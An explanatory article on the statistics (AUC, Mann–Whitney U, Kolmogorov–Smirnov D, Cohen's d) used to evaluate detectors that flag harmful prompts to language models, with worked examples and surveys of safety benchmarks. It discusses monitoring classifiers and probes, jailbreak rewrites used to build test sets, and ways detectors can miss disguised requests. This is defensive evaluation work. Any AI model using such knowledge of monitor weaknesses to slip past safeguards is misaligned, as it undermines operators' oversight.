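# Measuring how well a score separates harmful from benign prompts: ROC AUC, Cohen's d, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney

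## Prompt scores, thresholds and test sets

A prompt detector is a program that estimates how likely a message to an AI model is to ask for something harmful. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Gemini and Claude, use detectors because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not work reliably enough on its own. The detector gives each prompt a numerical score, and below, a higher score always means "more likely harmful". A useful detector mostly gives high scores to harmful prompts and low scores to benign ones. The separation is how far apart these two groups of scores are.

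Researchers usually report separation with one of four statistics: the area under the ROC curve (AUC), Cohen's d, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov D and the Mann–Whitney U. None of these requires choosing a threshold for blocking prompts. Accuracy does depend on the threshold, so a detector whose scores separate harmful from benign prompts well can still make poor decisions if its threshold is badly chosen.

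Four kinds of evidence help us judge how far to trust a measure of separation: mathematics and worked calculations, benchmark studies that report both separation and accuracy, controlled experiments, and tests on real user traffic. The calculations apply to any detector, but the other results are limited to the detectors and prompts tested.

### From prompt to score

Most scores come from a trained classifier, a probe, or a language model's own probability of refusing the prompt. A trained classifier is a separate model, often a language model, trained on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text (Meta's Llama Guard 3 is a common one). A probe is a much smaller classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the prompt. The probability of refusing can serve as a score because models tend to refuse harmful requests more often than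 harmless ones.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used all three in a single study. For Llama Guard 3 they took the log-probability of the verdict "unsafe" minus that of "safe". Their linear probe was a logistic regression on the activations of one layer. For the refusal score they added up the probabilities that the reply would begin with one of eight typical openers, such as "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", and took the logarithm. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, built a more elaborate refusal score from two lists of reply openings, one of refusals and one of agreements:

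s(x) = (mean log-probability of the refusal openings) − (mean log-probability of the agreement openings)

Here x is the prompt, and the model does not have to write a reply at all.

These scores are on different scales. A difference of log-probabilities can be negative or well above 1, while many probes output values between 0 and 1, and even then 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of harm. It makes little sense to compare raw scores from different detectors, so researchers compare how each detector's scores are distributed for harmful and for benign prompts.

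### From score to decision

Someone then has to pick a threshold, and the detector flags any prompt that scores above it and passes the rest. The system may refuse a flagged prompt or send it to a slower, better detector. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system built at Anthropic, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and sends about 10% of it to one that needs more.

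There is no standard way to pick the threshold. One common method is to set a limit on the false alarm rate. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, score a set of benign prompts and put the threshold where only the permitted share scores higher, which is about ten prompts out of 200 if the limit is 5%. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, minimise a weighted sum of error rates instead. They give a weight of 50 to the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts, 5 to the rate of missed attacks, and 2 to the false alarm rate on harmless cybersecurity questions that look like attacks. These weights are value judgements, and a company with other priorities would get a different threshold from the same scores.

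Ten made-up scores show what is at stake. Four prompts are harmful and six are benign.

| Score | True class | Threshold 0.35 | Threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | harmful | flag | flag |
| 0.8 | harmful | flag | flag |
| 0.7 | harmful | flag | flag |
| 0.6 | benign | flag (wrong) | pass |
| 0.5 | benign | flag (wrong) | pass |
| 0.4 | harmful | flag | pass (wrong) |
| 0.3 | benign | pass | pass |
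| 0.25 | benign | pass | pass |
| 0.15 | benign | pass | pass |
| 0.1 | benign | pass | pass |

Counting the decisions at 0.35 gives a two-by-two table, from which all the usual measures follow.

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 true positives (TP) | 2 false positives (FP) |
| Passed | 0 false negatives (FN) | 4 true negatives (TN) |

The true positive rate (TPR), which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right, and balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of benign prompts passed. Prevalence is the share of harmful prompts in the set and does not depend on the detector.

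| Measure | Formula | Threshold 0.35 | Threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | TP / (TP + FN) | 4/4 = 100% | 3/4 = 75% |
| FPR | FP / (FP + TN) | 2/6 = 33% | 0/6 = 0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 4/6 = 67% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 8/10 = 80% | 9/10 = 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 | 83% | 88% |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all | 40% | 40% |

Accuracy rises by ten points even though the scores are unchanged, so any statistic computed from the scores alone would be the same in both columns. The more accurate threshold is not obviously better, because it lets a harmful prompt through. Whether that is worse than two false alarms depends on what the prompt asks for.

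Accuracy also depends on prevalence. A threshold of 0.95 flags none of the ten prompts here but still gives 60% accuracy, because six of them are benign. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) uses data in which only 3.7% of the prompt–response pairs are harmful, so a detector that flagged nothing would be 96.3% accurate. The study gives more weight to measures that focus on the harmful class, such as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. Balanced accuracy also corrects for this, since a detector that flags nothing always scores 50%.

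Precision drops most when harmful prompts are rare. Suppose the detector has the same TPR and FPR at threshold 0.35, but only 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful. It flags all 10, plus a third of the 990 benign ones, or 330. Precision falls from 67% to 10/340, or about 3%, while TPR, FPR and balanced accuracy stay the same.

### Curves, effect sizes and p-values

The threshold of 0.35 or 0.65 was arbitrary, and it is natural to ask what happens at all the others. Two curves answer this.

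A cumulative distribution curve shows, for each possible score, the share of a class's scores at or below it. At 0.35 the harmful curve is at 0 of 4 and the benign curve is at 4 of 6. At 0.65 they are at 1 of 4 and 6 of 6. Prompts scoring at or below the threshold pass, so the harmful curve equals 1 − TPR and the benign curve equals 1 − FPR. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov D is the largest vertical gap between the two curves.

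The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR, with one point per threshold. The threshold of 0.65 gives an FPR of 0 and a TPR of 0.75, and 0.35 gives an FPR of 0.33 and a TPR of 1. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so the point can only move up or to the right. AUC, the area under this curve, is also the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting half. Many papers call it AUROC.

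An effect size measures how large a difference is, on a scale that does not automatically grow with the number of prompts. In the example above, the harmful scores average 0.70 and the benign scores about 0.32, a gap of about 0.38. Whether that gap is large depends on how much scores vary within each class, so Cohen's d divides it by a standard deviation.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a null hypothesis were true. Here the null hypothesis is that the scores of harmful and benign prompts come from the same distribution. There are 210 ways to assign four "harmful" labels to ten scores, and in 4 of them the harmful average exceeds the benign average by at least the observed amount, so p = 4/210, or about 0.019. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but the p-value does not measure the size of the gap.

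### Where the test prompts come from

To compute these measures, researchers need prompts that they already know are harmful or benign. They usually take harmful prompts from one or more public collections and benign prompts from others, and treat each collection's label as correct.

| Collection | Class | Make-up |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | harmful | 520 instructions |
| HarmBench | harmful | requests from several categories of harm |
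| StrongREJECT | harmful | challenging requests for testing refusals |
| MaliciousInstruct | harmful | 100 instructions |
| JailbreakBench | both | 100 harmful requests, plus benign ones close to them in style |
| XSTest | both | 200 unsafe prompts, plus safe ones for testing over-refusal |
| WildJailbreak | both | harmful and harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrapping |
| Alpaca, Dolly, UltraChat | benign | ordinary instructions and conversations |
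| WildChat, ToxicChat | mostly benign | messages from real chatbot users |
| OR-Bench | benign | harmless requests that models tend to refuse |
| OpenAI Moderation | both | 1,680 labelled samples |
| Aegis 1.0 and 2.0 | both | 1,199 and 1,964 labelled samples in the test parts |
| WildGuardTest | both | 1,725 samples, many of them jailbreak attempts |

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's safety training. The sizes of AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench come from *ALTSTEER* (2026), the size of XSTest's unsafe part comes from *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), and the sizes of the moderation sets at the bottom come from Yang and colleagues.

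The collections of harmful prompts are less varied than their sizes suggest. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that over 45% of AdvBench's prompts are near-identical to others in the set at a strict similarity cut-off of 0.95. At a looser cut-off of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench has a smaller share of duplicates, at 16%. A detector that recognises one phrasing in AdvBench may therefore be counted as correct dozens of times, and the set's 520 prompts provide fewer than 520 independent observations.

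Benign prompts come in three broad kinds. Instruction data such as Dolly are easy to get and clearly harmless, but people wrote them to train models, and they don't look much like what users type. Real chats are closer to actual use. Hard benign prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones in topic or wording. Security experts assembled a set of these for Kramár and colleagues, including requests to explain how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax worked. Mishra and colleagues made 236 of their hard benign prompts by changing one or two words in ordinary Alpaca instructions so that they sounded violent or criminal. The kind of benign prompt a study uses can greatly change the separation it measures.

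The test prompts should also be new to the detector, so they need to be checked against the training data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* compared evaluation prompts with a safety corpus used in training and found that only 2 of AdvBench's 520 prompts overlapped, but 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts did. Kramár and colleagues found that 1,711 of their 2,147 long attack prompts shared a core request with the training data, which left 436 for a clean test.

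### Who decides the class ratio

Researchers mostly choose the ratio of harmful to benign prompts in a test set. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) pair each harmful collection with each benign one and randomly cut the larger down to the size of the smaller, so the prevalence of harmful prompts is always 50%. Mishra and colleagues use one test set with 410 harmful and 638 benign prompts (39% prevalence) and another with 1,712 harmful and 536 benign prompts (76%).

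Sometimes the ratio of harmful to benign prompts is a by-product of how the prompts were made. The test data of Kramár and colleagues contain 918 short attack prompts and 17,108 more made by applying a list of known jailbreak rewrites to them. A longer list would have produced a larger harmful class, even with no change in what users ask of Gemini.

Equal classes make a comparison easy to read, and a test set with only three harmful prompts would be useless for estimating the true positive rate. But the prevalence of harmful prompts in a balanced set is a design choice, not an estimate of how often users ask for harmful things.

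The real figure is hard to measure, because someone would have to label a huge sample of private traffic to find a few harmful prompts. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic. That rate includes both true and false positives, and it covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But if the system caught at least half of the harmful exchanges about such weapons, they made up at most 0.1% of the traffic, about 500 times less than in a test set with equal classes.

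## AUC, Mann–Whitney U and Kolmogorov–Smirnov D: what each computes

AUC, U and D all depend only on the order in which a detector ranks the prompts. We can compute all three by hand from the ten made-up scores in the previous section. From highest score to lowest, the prompts are three harmful, two benign, one harmful and four benign.

### Building the ROC curve

With a threshold above 0.9, the detector flags nothing, so TPR and FPR are both 0 and the curve begins in the bottom left corner. The threshold then drops past one score at a time. Each newly flagged harmful prompt moves the curve up by 1/4, since there are four of them, and each newly flagged benign prompt moves it right by 1/6, since there are six.

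| Threshold just below | Newly flagged | FPR | TPR | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | harmful | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | harmful | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | harmful | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | benign | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | benign | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | harmful | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | benign | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | benign | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.15 | benign | 0.83 | 1 | 0.17 |
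| 0.1 | benign | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The curve is a staircase from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The area under it divides into six columns, one for each step to the right, each 1/6 wide. The first two are 0.75 high and the other four are 1 high, so the area is (0.75 + 0.75 + 4)/6 = 0.917. A perfect detector's curve would rise straight to the top before moving right, giving an area of 1. Scores unrelated to harm would keep the curve close to the diagonal, with an area of about 0.5.

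### The same area as a count of pairs

U is the number of harmful-benign pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher. With four harmful and six benign prompts, there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The harmful prompts at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 each score higher than all six benign prompts. The one at 0.4 scores higher than four of them and lower than the two at 0.5 and 0.6. So U = 6 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 22, and dividing by the number of pairs gives 22/24 = 0.917, the same as the area under the ROC curve.

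This is no coincidence, and the proof is short. Take m harmful and n benign prompts, with no ties for now. For benign prompt j, let W_j be the number of harmful prompts that outscore it. When the threshold drops past prompt j, the curve moves right by 1/n. At that moment the detector has flagged exactly those W_j harmful prompts, so the curve is at height W_j/m, and the column under this step has area W_j/(mn). Adding up the columns gives

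AUC = (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_n) / (mn) = U / (mn),

because the sum of the W_j counts each pair that a harmful prompt wins exactly once. U/(mn) is the share of pairs that the harmful prompt wins, which is why AUC can also be read as a probability.

Henry Mann and Donald Whitney published their test of whether one of two random quantities tends to be larger than the other in 1947. Frank Wilcoxon had proposed an equivalent test based on ranks two years earlier, which is why many papers add his name. The usual references for the test's link to the ROC curve are Donald Bamber's 1975 paper and James Hanley and Barbara McNeil's 1982 paper.

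Using ranks is also the quick way to compute U. With the ten scores ranked from 1 (lowest) to 10, the harmful prompts have ranks 5, 8, 9 and 10, which add up to 32. The lowest possible rank sum for four prompts is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, so U = 32 − 10 = 22. This takes one sort instead of a comparison of every pair, which helps with large test sets. One of the test sets of Mishra and colleagues has 410 harmful and 638 benign prompts, which form 261,580 pairs.

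U alone is hard to interpret because it grows with the number of prompts. If we duplicate each benign prompt in the example, U doubles to 44 even though the detector hasn't changed. AUC stays the same because the number of pairs also doubles. U is mostly useful for computing AUC or a p-value.

A tied pair counts as half a win. If the harmful prompt at 0.4 had scored 0.5 instead, the same as a benign one, no threshold could separate the two, so the curve would go up and right at once, along a diagonal. The area under that diagonal step is halfway between the areas the curve would enclose by going up first and by going right first, so the pair counts half. U becomes 22.5 and AUC becomes 0.9375. If ties counted as full wins, a worthless detector would get an AUC above 0.5, and one that gave every prompt the same score would get a perfect 1, as Tasche (2009) explains in *Estimating discriminatory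 power and PD curves*.

A detector that answers only yes or no gives many prompts tied scores, so its ROC curve has a single point between its two corners. Straight lines join that point to the corners, and the area under them is (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, which is the balanced accuracy. If the example's detector reported only its yes-or-no answers at the threshold of 0.35, its AUC would fall from 0.917 to 0.833. An AUC computed from yes-or-no answers is therefore not comparable with one computed from scores, even if both come from the same model.

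### D and the best single threshold

The first step in finding D is to plot the two cumulative curves on the same axes, with the score running from left to right. The benign curve starts rising at a score of 0.1, reaches 4/6 by 0.3, stays flat until 0.5, and reaches 1 at 0.6. The harmful curve stays at 0 until 0.4, where it steps up to 1/4. It then stays flat until 0.7 and reaches 1 at 0.9 after three more steps.

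The vertical gap between the curves grows to 0.67 at a score of 0.3, narrows when the harmful curve first steps up, and is widest from 0.6 until just before 0.7. There the benign curve is at 1 and the harmful curve is at 0.25, so D = 0.75. Andrey Kolmogorov introduced this kind of distance in 1933 to compare a sample with a theoretical distribution, and Nikolai Smirnov extended it to two samples in 1939.

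The gap has a direct meaning for a detector. Since the benign curve shows 1 − FPR and the harmful curve 1 − TPR, it equals

(1 − FPR) − (1 − TPR) = TPR − FPR.

The last column of the table above therefore lists the gap at every threshold, and D is its largest entry. William Youden proposed TPR − FPR in 1950 as a rating for diagnostic tests, and it is usually called Youden's J. On the ROC plot, J is the height of the curve above the diagonal.

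Balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so its maximum over all thresholds is (1 + D)/2. In the example, this is 87.5%, which matches the 88% from the previous section at a threshold of 0.65. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* (Tasche, 2006) gives the equivalent result for errors. With classes of equal size, the lowest possible error rate is ½ − D/2, which is 12.5% in the example.

D ignores the sign of the gap, so reversing the ranking of all ten prompts lowers AUC to 0.083 but leaves D at 0.75. The formula then describes a rule that flags low scores. *ROC curves for spatial point patterns and presence-absence data* (Baddeley, Rubak and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by defining Youden's index to count only heights above the diagonal.

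D also tends to be somewhat too high in small test sets, because it is a maximum and so includes chance differences between the two curves. Even if the scores are unrelated to harm, the curves never coincide exactly in a finite sample without ties, so D is above 0. For large samples, its average in that case is roughly 0.87 × √((m + n)/(mn)). With 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, that is about 0.12, which gives an apparent best balanced accuracy of 56% when the true value is 50%. AUC has no such bias, because it averages 0.5 over many samples when the scores are unrelated to harm. The accuracy computed from D is also somewhat too high, since the same prompts are used to choose the threshold and to measure its accuracy.

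### An average and a maximum

AUC and D look like different kinds of object, an area and a distance. They are in fact two summaries of the same gap. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, proves that

AUC = ½ + the average of TPR − FPR,

where the average gives equal weight to every share of prompts flagged: the top 10% counts as much as the top 20%, and so on. The example bears this out. The entries in the last column of the table add up to 4.17, which over ten equal steps makes an average of 0.417, and ½ + 0.417 = 0.917. Adeodato and Melo (2016), in *On the equivalence between Kolmogorov-Smirnov and ROC curve metrics for binary classification*, had reached the same identity geometrically, by turning one plot into the other with a transformation that preserves area.

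D is the largest gap between TPR and FPR, and AUC − ½ is the average gap. Neither changes with the prevalence of harmful prompts, because TPR and FPR are shares within a class. But they leave out different information, as a comparison of three detectors on ten prompts each shows (H for harmful, B for benign).

| Order, highest score first | AUC | D | TPR with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
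| H H H B B H B B B B | 0.917 | 0.75 | 75% |
| H H B H H B B B B B | 0.917 | 0.83 | 50% |
| H H H B B B B B B H | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75% |

The top row is the running example. In the bottom row, the fourth harmful prompt has dropped from sixth place to last. AUC falls a lot, but D stays the same because the prompt was already missed at the best threshold, and D does not depend on how far below the threshold a missed prompt falls. The middle row has the same AUC as the top row but a different curve. Its D is higher, but it catches only half the harmful prompts before its first false alarm.

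Which detector is best depends on the false positive rate (FPR) an operator can accept, and AUC mostly reflects rates too high to be acceptable. It is the average height of the ROC curve over FPRs from 0 to 1, so nine tenths of the range it covers has an FPR above 10%. Adeodato and Melo object that D, by contrast, describes a single operating point, which rarely fits what a business needs.

When a paper reports only AUC, a reader can still estimate D roughly. The ROC curve can never be more than D above the diagonal or rise above 1, so AUC is at most 1 − (1 − D)²/2. An AUC of 0.90 therefore requires a D of at least 0.55, and a best balanced accuracy of at least 78%. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it only gets flatter from left to right, AUC is also at least (1 + D)/2, so the best balanced accuracy cannot exceed AUC. With a concave curve, an AUC of 0.90 thus corresponds to a best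 balanced accuracy between 78% and 90%. If both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread, the figure is about 82%. The last detector in the table, whose curve is not concave, exceeds the upper limit, with a best balanced accuracy of 87.5% and an AUC of only 0.75.

### What a ranking leaves out

Applying any strictly increasing function, such as a logarithm, to all the scores leaves AUC, U and D unchanged, because the prompts stay in the same order. In each pair, the same prompt still scores higher, and the thresholds produce the same points on the ROC curve. All three are therefore the same whether a detector outputs a probability or its logarithm.

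AUC is useful for comparing detectors because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test how well six language models recognise danger before they begin to answer. For each prompt, the paper looks at the words that a model's internal state makes most available for output at each layer, and counts how many are safety-related. Raw counts are hard to compare across models because vocabularies and numbers of layers differ, so the paper uses AUC to compare the counts for 313 forbidden requests with those for harmless prompts that sound alarming. The counts are whole numbers, so ties are likely. The paper's printed formula counts only strict wins, but the paper also states that a model with no signal gets about 0.5, which holds only if ties count half.

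Rounding is not a strictly increasing function, so it can change the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, the standard conversion from log-odds to probability turns both 40 and 50 into exactly 1, which ties two prompts that the detector had ranked clearly. Computing AUC from the raw scores is safer.

Because of this invariance, AUC and D don't measure calibration, which is whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm. Dividing all ten scores in the example by 10 turns the 0.9 into 0.09 but leaves AUC and D unchanged. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) also treats calibration as separate from ranking, and counts a forecast of 0.8 as calibrated if about 80% of such cases turn out positive.

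Unlike AUC and D, calibration also depends on prevalence. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm in a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. That score is then nine times as common among harmful prompts as among benign ones. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic, the odds that a prompt with that score is harmful are 9 to 999, or a chance of about 0.9%.

Banks have dealt with this distinction for decades. A lender scores borrowers by how likely they are to default, which is the same statistical problem with defaulters in place of harmful prompts (though a high credit score usually means a good borrower, so the two classes swap places). Both AUC and D are standard there, and AUC is often rescaled to 2 × AUC − 1, called the "accuracy ratio" or "Gini coefficient", which is 0.83 for the running example. Tasche, writing in 2006 at Germany's central bank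 about the Basel II banking rules, points out that if a measure does not involve the overall default rate, a bank can compute it on a sample with an unrepresentative share of defaulters. Prompt test sets nearly always have an unrepresentative share of harmful prompts. Beyond ranking, the Basel rules also required banks to compare the default rate they had predicted for each grade of borrower with the rate that followed.

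D, unlike AUC, corresponds to a particular threshold, but that threshold is best only if missing one percent of harmful prompts is exactly as bad as flagging one percent of benign ones. In the example, D occurs at a threshold of 0.65 rather than 0.35. If misses are five times as bad as false alarms, however, 0.35 is the better choice, because missing 25% of harmful prompts at 0.65 gives a weighted loss of 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, while flagging 33% of benign prompts at 0.35 gives a loss of only 0.33.

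### Equal means, unequal spreads

AUC and D can disagree completely. Let benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let harmful scores have the same mean but a standard deviation of 10. For normal scores in general, the formula in Tasche's 2009 paper, turned round so that high scores mean harm, is

AUC = Φ( (μ_H − μ_B) / √(σ_H² + σ_B²) ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each class and Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. With equal means this is Φ(0), or exactly 0.5. By AUC, the detector is worthless.

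The Kolmogorov–Smirnov D is 0.40, so the score does partly separate harmful from benign prompts. At a threshold of 2.16, the detector flags 41.5% of the harmful prompts and only 1.5% of the benign ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 70%. The gap at −2.16 is the same size but in the opposite direction, because many harmful scores are also extremely low. The ROC curve therefore runs above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, and these two parts cancel in the AUC, leaving it near 0.5.

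In *Detection Coherence of Tests*, Grendár (2026) uses this same pair of distributions to show what he calls the blind spot of the Mann–Whitney test. The test's p-value assumes that the two distributions are identical, but the test can detect only differences that move the AUC away from 0.5. In his simulations with equal groups, it detected the difference in about 9.5% of samples, regardless of sample size. When he shifted the mean of one distribution by half a standard deviation and kept the spreads equal, the detection rate approached 100% at a sample size of around 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has no such blind spot, since D is 0 only when the two distributions are the same. The mathematician Boris Gnedenko described the Mann–Whitney test's blind spot in 1958.

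A simpler case, which Grendár credits to Zaremba, can be put in terms of prompts. Every benign prompt scores 0, half of the harmful prompts score +1, and the other half score −1. A detector could produce these scores if it recognised blunt requests but rated disguised ones as more innocent than benign prompts. AUC is again 0.5, but any threshold between 0 and 1 catches half of the harmful prompts with no false alarms.

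Grendár concludes that researchers should abandon the Mann–Whitney test in its usual form. That seems right for testing whether two sets of scores differ in any way. His argument is a weaker objection to using AUC as a description, because AUC correctly measures how often a harmful prompt outscores a benign one, even when it equals 0.5. He also accepts tests whose null hypothesis is that AUC equals 0.5. An AUC of 0.5 does not prove that the scores contain no information.

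D also misses some of that information, because it too allows only one threshold. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) points out that flagging everything above a threshold, the usual rule, may not be the best way to use a score. Here a much better rule is to flag any score more than 2.16 from zero in either direction. That catches 83% of the harmful prompts with a false positive rate of 3%, a gap of 0.80 instead of 0.40. A common formula, given in *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022), equates D with 1 minus the overlap of the two distributions. The overlap here is 0.20, so the formula would give 0.80, twice the true D. As Tasche's 2006 paper notes, the formula requires that the likelihood ratio always move in one direction as the score rises. The likelihood ratio is how much more common a given score is in one class than in the other.

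As Chen and Lei (2026) explain in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, ranking prompts by that ratio gives the best possible ROC curve. In the example with equal means, this is the same as ranking prompts by their distance from zero, which raises AUC from 0.50 to 0.94 with the same detector and the same prompts. An ROC curve that crosses the diagonal may be a sign of a similar problem, but the crossing is visible only if the curve is plotted.

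## Cohen's d and how unequal classes distort it

AUC, U and D ignore how far apart two scores are, as long as their order stays the same. Cohen's d takes the distances into account. It is the gap between the two mean scores, measured in standard deviations:

d = (M_H − M_B) / s_p, where s_p² = ((m − 1)s_H² + (n − 1)s_B²) / (m + n − 2)

M and s are the mean and standard deviation of each class, and there are m harmful and n benign prompts. The pooled standard deviation s_p combines the two standard deviations, weighting each class by its size minus one. This weighting causes many of the problems described below.

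In the running example of ten scores, the mean is 0.70 for the harmful prompts and 0.317 for the benign ones, a gap of 0.383. The squared distances from the class mean add up to 0.140 for the harmful scores and 0.193 for the benign scores. Dividing their sum, 0.333, by 4 + 6 − 2 = 8 gives a pooled variance of 0.0417 and a pooled standard deviation of 0.204, so d = 0.383/0.204 = 1.88. The made-up detector separates harmful from benign prompts about as well as height separates men from women. *Resolving power* (Beam, 2023) gives average heights of 178.4 cm for men and 164.7 cm for women, with standard deviations of 7.6 and 7.1 cm, which works out to a d of about 1.86.

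### From d to AUC, D and the true positive rate

Suppose both classes have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation σ. The means are then dσ apart, and d alone determines the whole ROC curve.

To get AUC, pick one harmful and one benign prompt at random. The difference between their scores is normal with mean dσ and standard deviation σ√2, because the two variances add up. The harmful prompt wins when the difference is above zero, so

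AUC = Φ(d/√2).

D is the gap between the cumulative curves at its widest, which is where the two bell curves cross, halfway between the means. A threshold there lies d/2 standard deviations below the harmful mean and d/2 above the benign mean. The TPR is therefore Φ(d/2) and the FPR is 1 − Φ(d/2), which gives

D = 2Φ(d/2) − 1.

For an FPR of 1%, the threshold has to be 2.326 standard deviations above the benign mean. The harmful mean is d standard deviations above the benign mean, so

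TPR at 1% FPR = Φ(d − 2.326).

| d | AUC | D | Best balanced accuracy | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.714 | 0.31 | 66% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.68 | 84% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.87 | 93% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 98% | 95% |

When d increases from 2 to 3, AUC rises by only 0.06, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false alarm rate doubles. Catching 90% of them at that rate requires a d of about 3.6.

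For the ten scores, the formulas predict an AUC of 0.908 and a D of 0.65, while the actual values are 0.917 and 0.75. The match can be worse on real data. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses the AUC formula to estimate how well a random direction in a model's activations separates multiple-choice prompts from free-form ones. The predicted AUC was 0.570 and the measured average was 0.599. The quantity behind the prediction varied by a factor of 8.2 across models, but the measured AUC stayed between 0.593 and 0.605. One possible reason is that the two kinds of prompt lack the equal spreads that the formula requires. The paper offers the formula only as an order-of-magnitude account.

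### Is a d of 0.8 large?

Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. He wanted his colleagues to work out in advance how many participants a study needed, which required guessing the size of the effect. By "medium" he meant a difference visible to the naked eye of a careful observer, and he put "large" as far above medium as "small" was below it. His short primer on sample sizes, Cohen (1992), covers only these three levels, with examples in his 1988 book.

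Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls the values arbitrary and considers them useful only when a finding is so new that there is nothing to compare it with. Cohen also suggested comparing an effect with those in past research. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, criticize both approaches.

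A d of 0.8 is small for a prompt detector, which has to decide about one prompt at a time. According to the table, a detector with this d misses 94% of harmful prompts if it may flag only 1% of benign ones. The label "large" made more sense in Cohen's field because psychologists mostly compare group averages, and a modest shift in an average can matter a great deal. Lakens gives the example of an intervention that reliably reduces suicides with a d of 0.1.

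The same scores can be "large" on Cohen's scale for d and barely "acceptable" on one used for AUC. *Ready to ROC?*, a tutorial on ROC analysis, quotes the AUC scale, on which 0.7 to 0.8 is "acceptable" and anything above 0.9 is "excellent", but advises against using any such scale. Rice and Harris, who drew up a table of equivalents between AUC, d and the correlation r for forensic psychology, also urge researchers to give numbers instead of words.

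### The same distance under the name d′

Signal detection theory grew out of wartime work on radar, and psychologists took it up in the 1950s. Its name for the same distance is d′ ("d prime"), and papers on language models often use that name. Some of them never compute a mean or a standard deviation at all. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, works backwards from AUC:

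d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

Tsatsos trained probes for harmful prompts on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to models that developers had later trained from those bases, to find out how much of the separation survives. AUC is an awkward scale for this because it flattens out near the top. In the Llama family, the old probe had an average AUC of 0.897 on a successor that had learned from another model's reasoning (a "distilled" model), and a new probe trained on that successor had 0.930. The AUCs differ by only 0.033, but converting them to d′ gives 1.79 and 2.09, a loss of about 14%. Tsatsos averages the ratio over eight test splits and gets a loss of 12%.

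The d′ scale also made it possible to predict how much separation the old probe would keep. In the distilled models, the direction in activation space from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 30° to 35°. If each class were normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, and this turn were the only change, the old probe would keep a share of its d′ equal to the cosine of the angle, or 82% to 86%. The probes kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos treats the difference as exploratory because it is based on only four model families. The AUCs also depended strongly on which benign prompts the test used.

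A d′ computed from AUC adds no information to AUC. It is infinite when AUC is 1, and it is reliable only to the extent that the scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread.

Another route to d′ needs only a TPR and an FPR. With z as the inverse of Φ,

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR).

d′ suits studies of refusals, where a model either refuses or answers, so there is no score to average. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to refusals on HarmBench and XSTest, and *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) does the same for models that also accept images. Both also report c = −½(z(TPR) + z(FPR)), which is lower when the model refuses more readily. A new instruction that makes a model refuse more harmful and benign prompts alike lowers c but can leave d′ unchanged.

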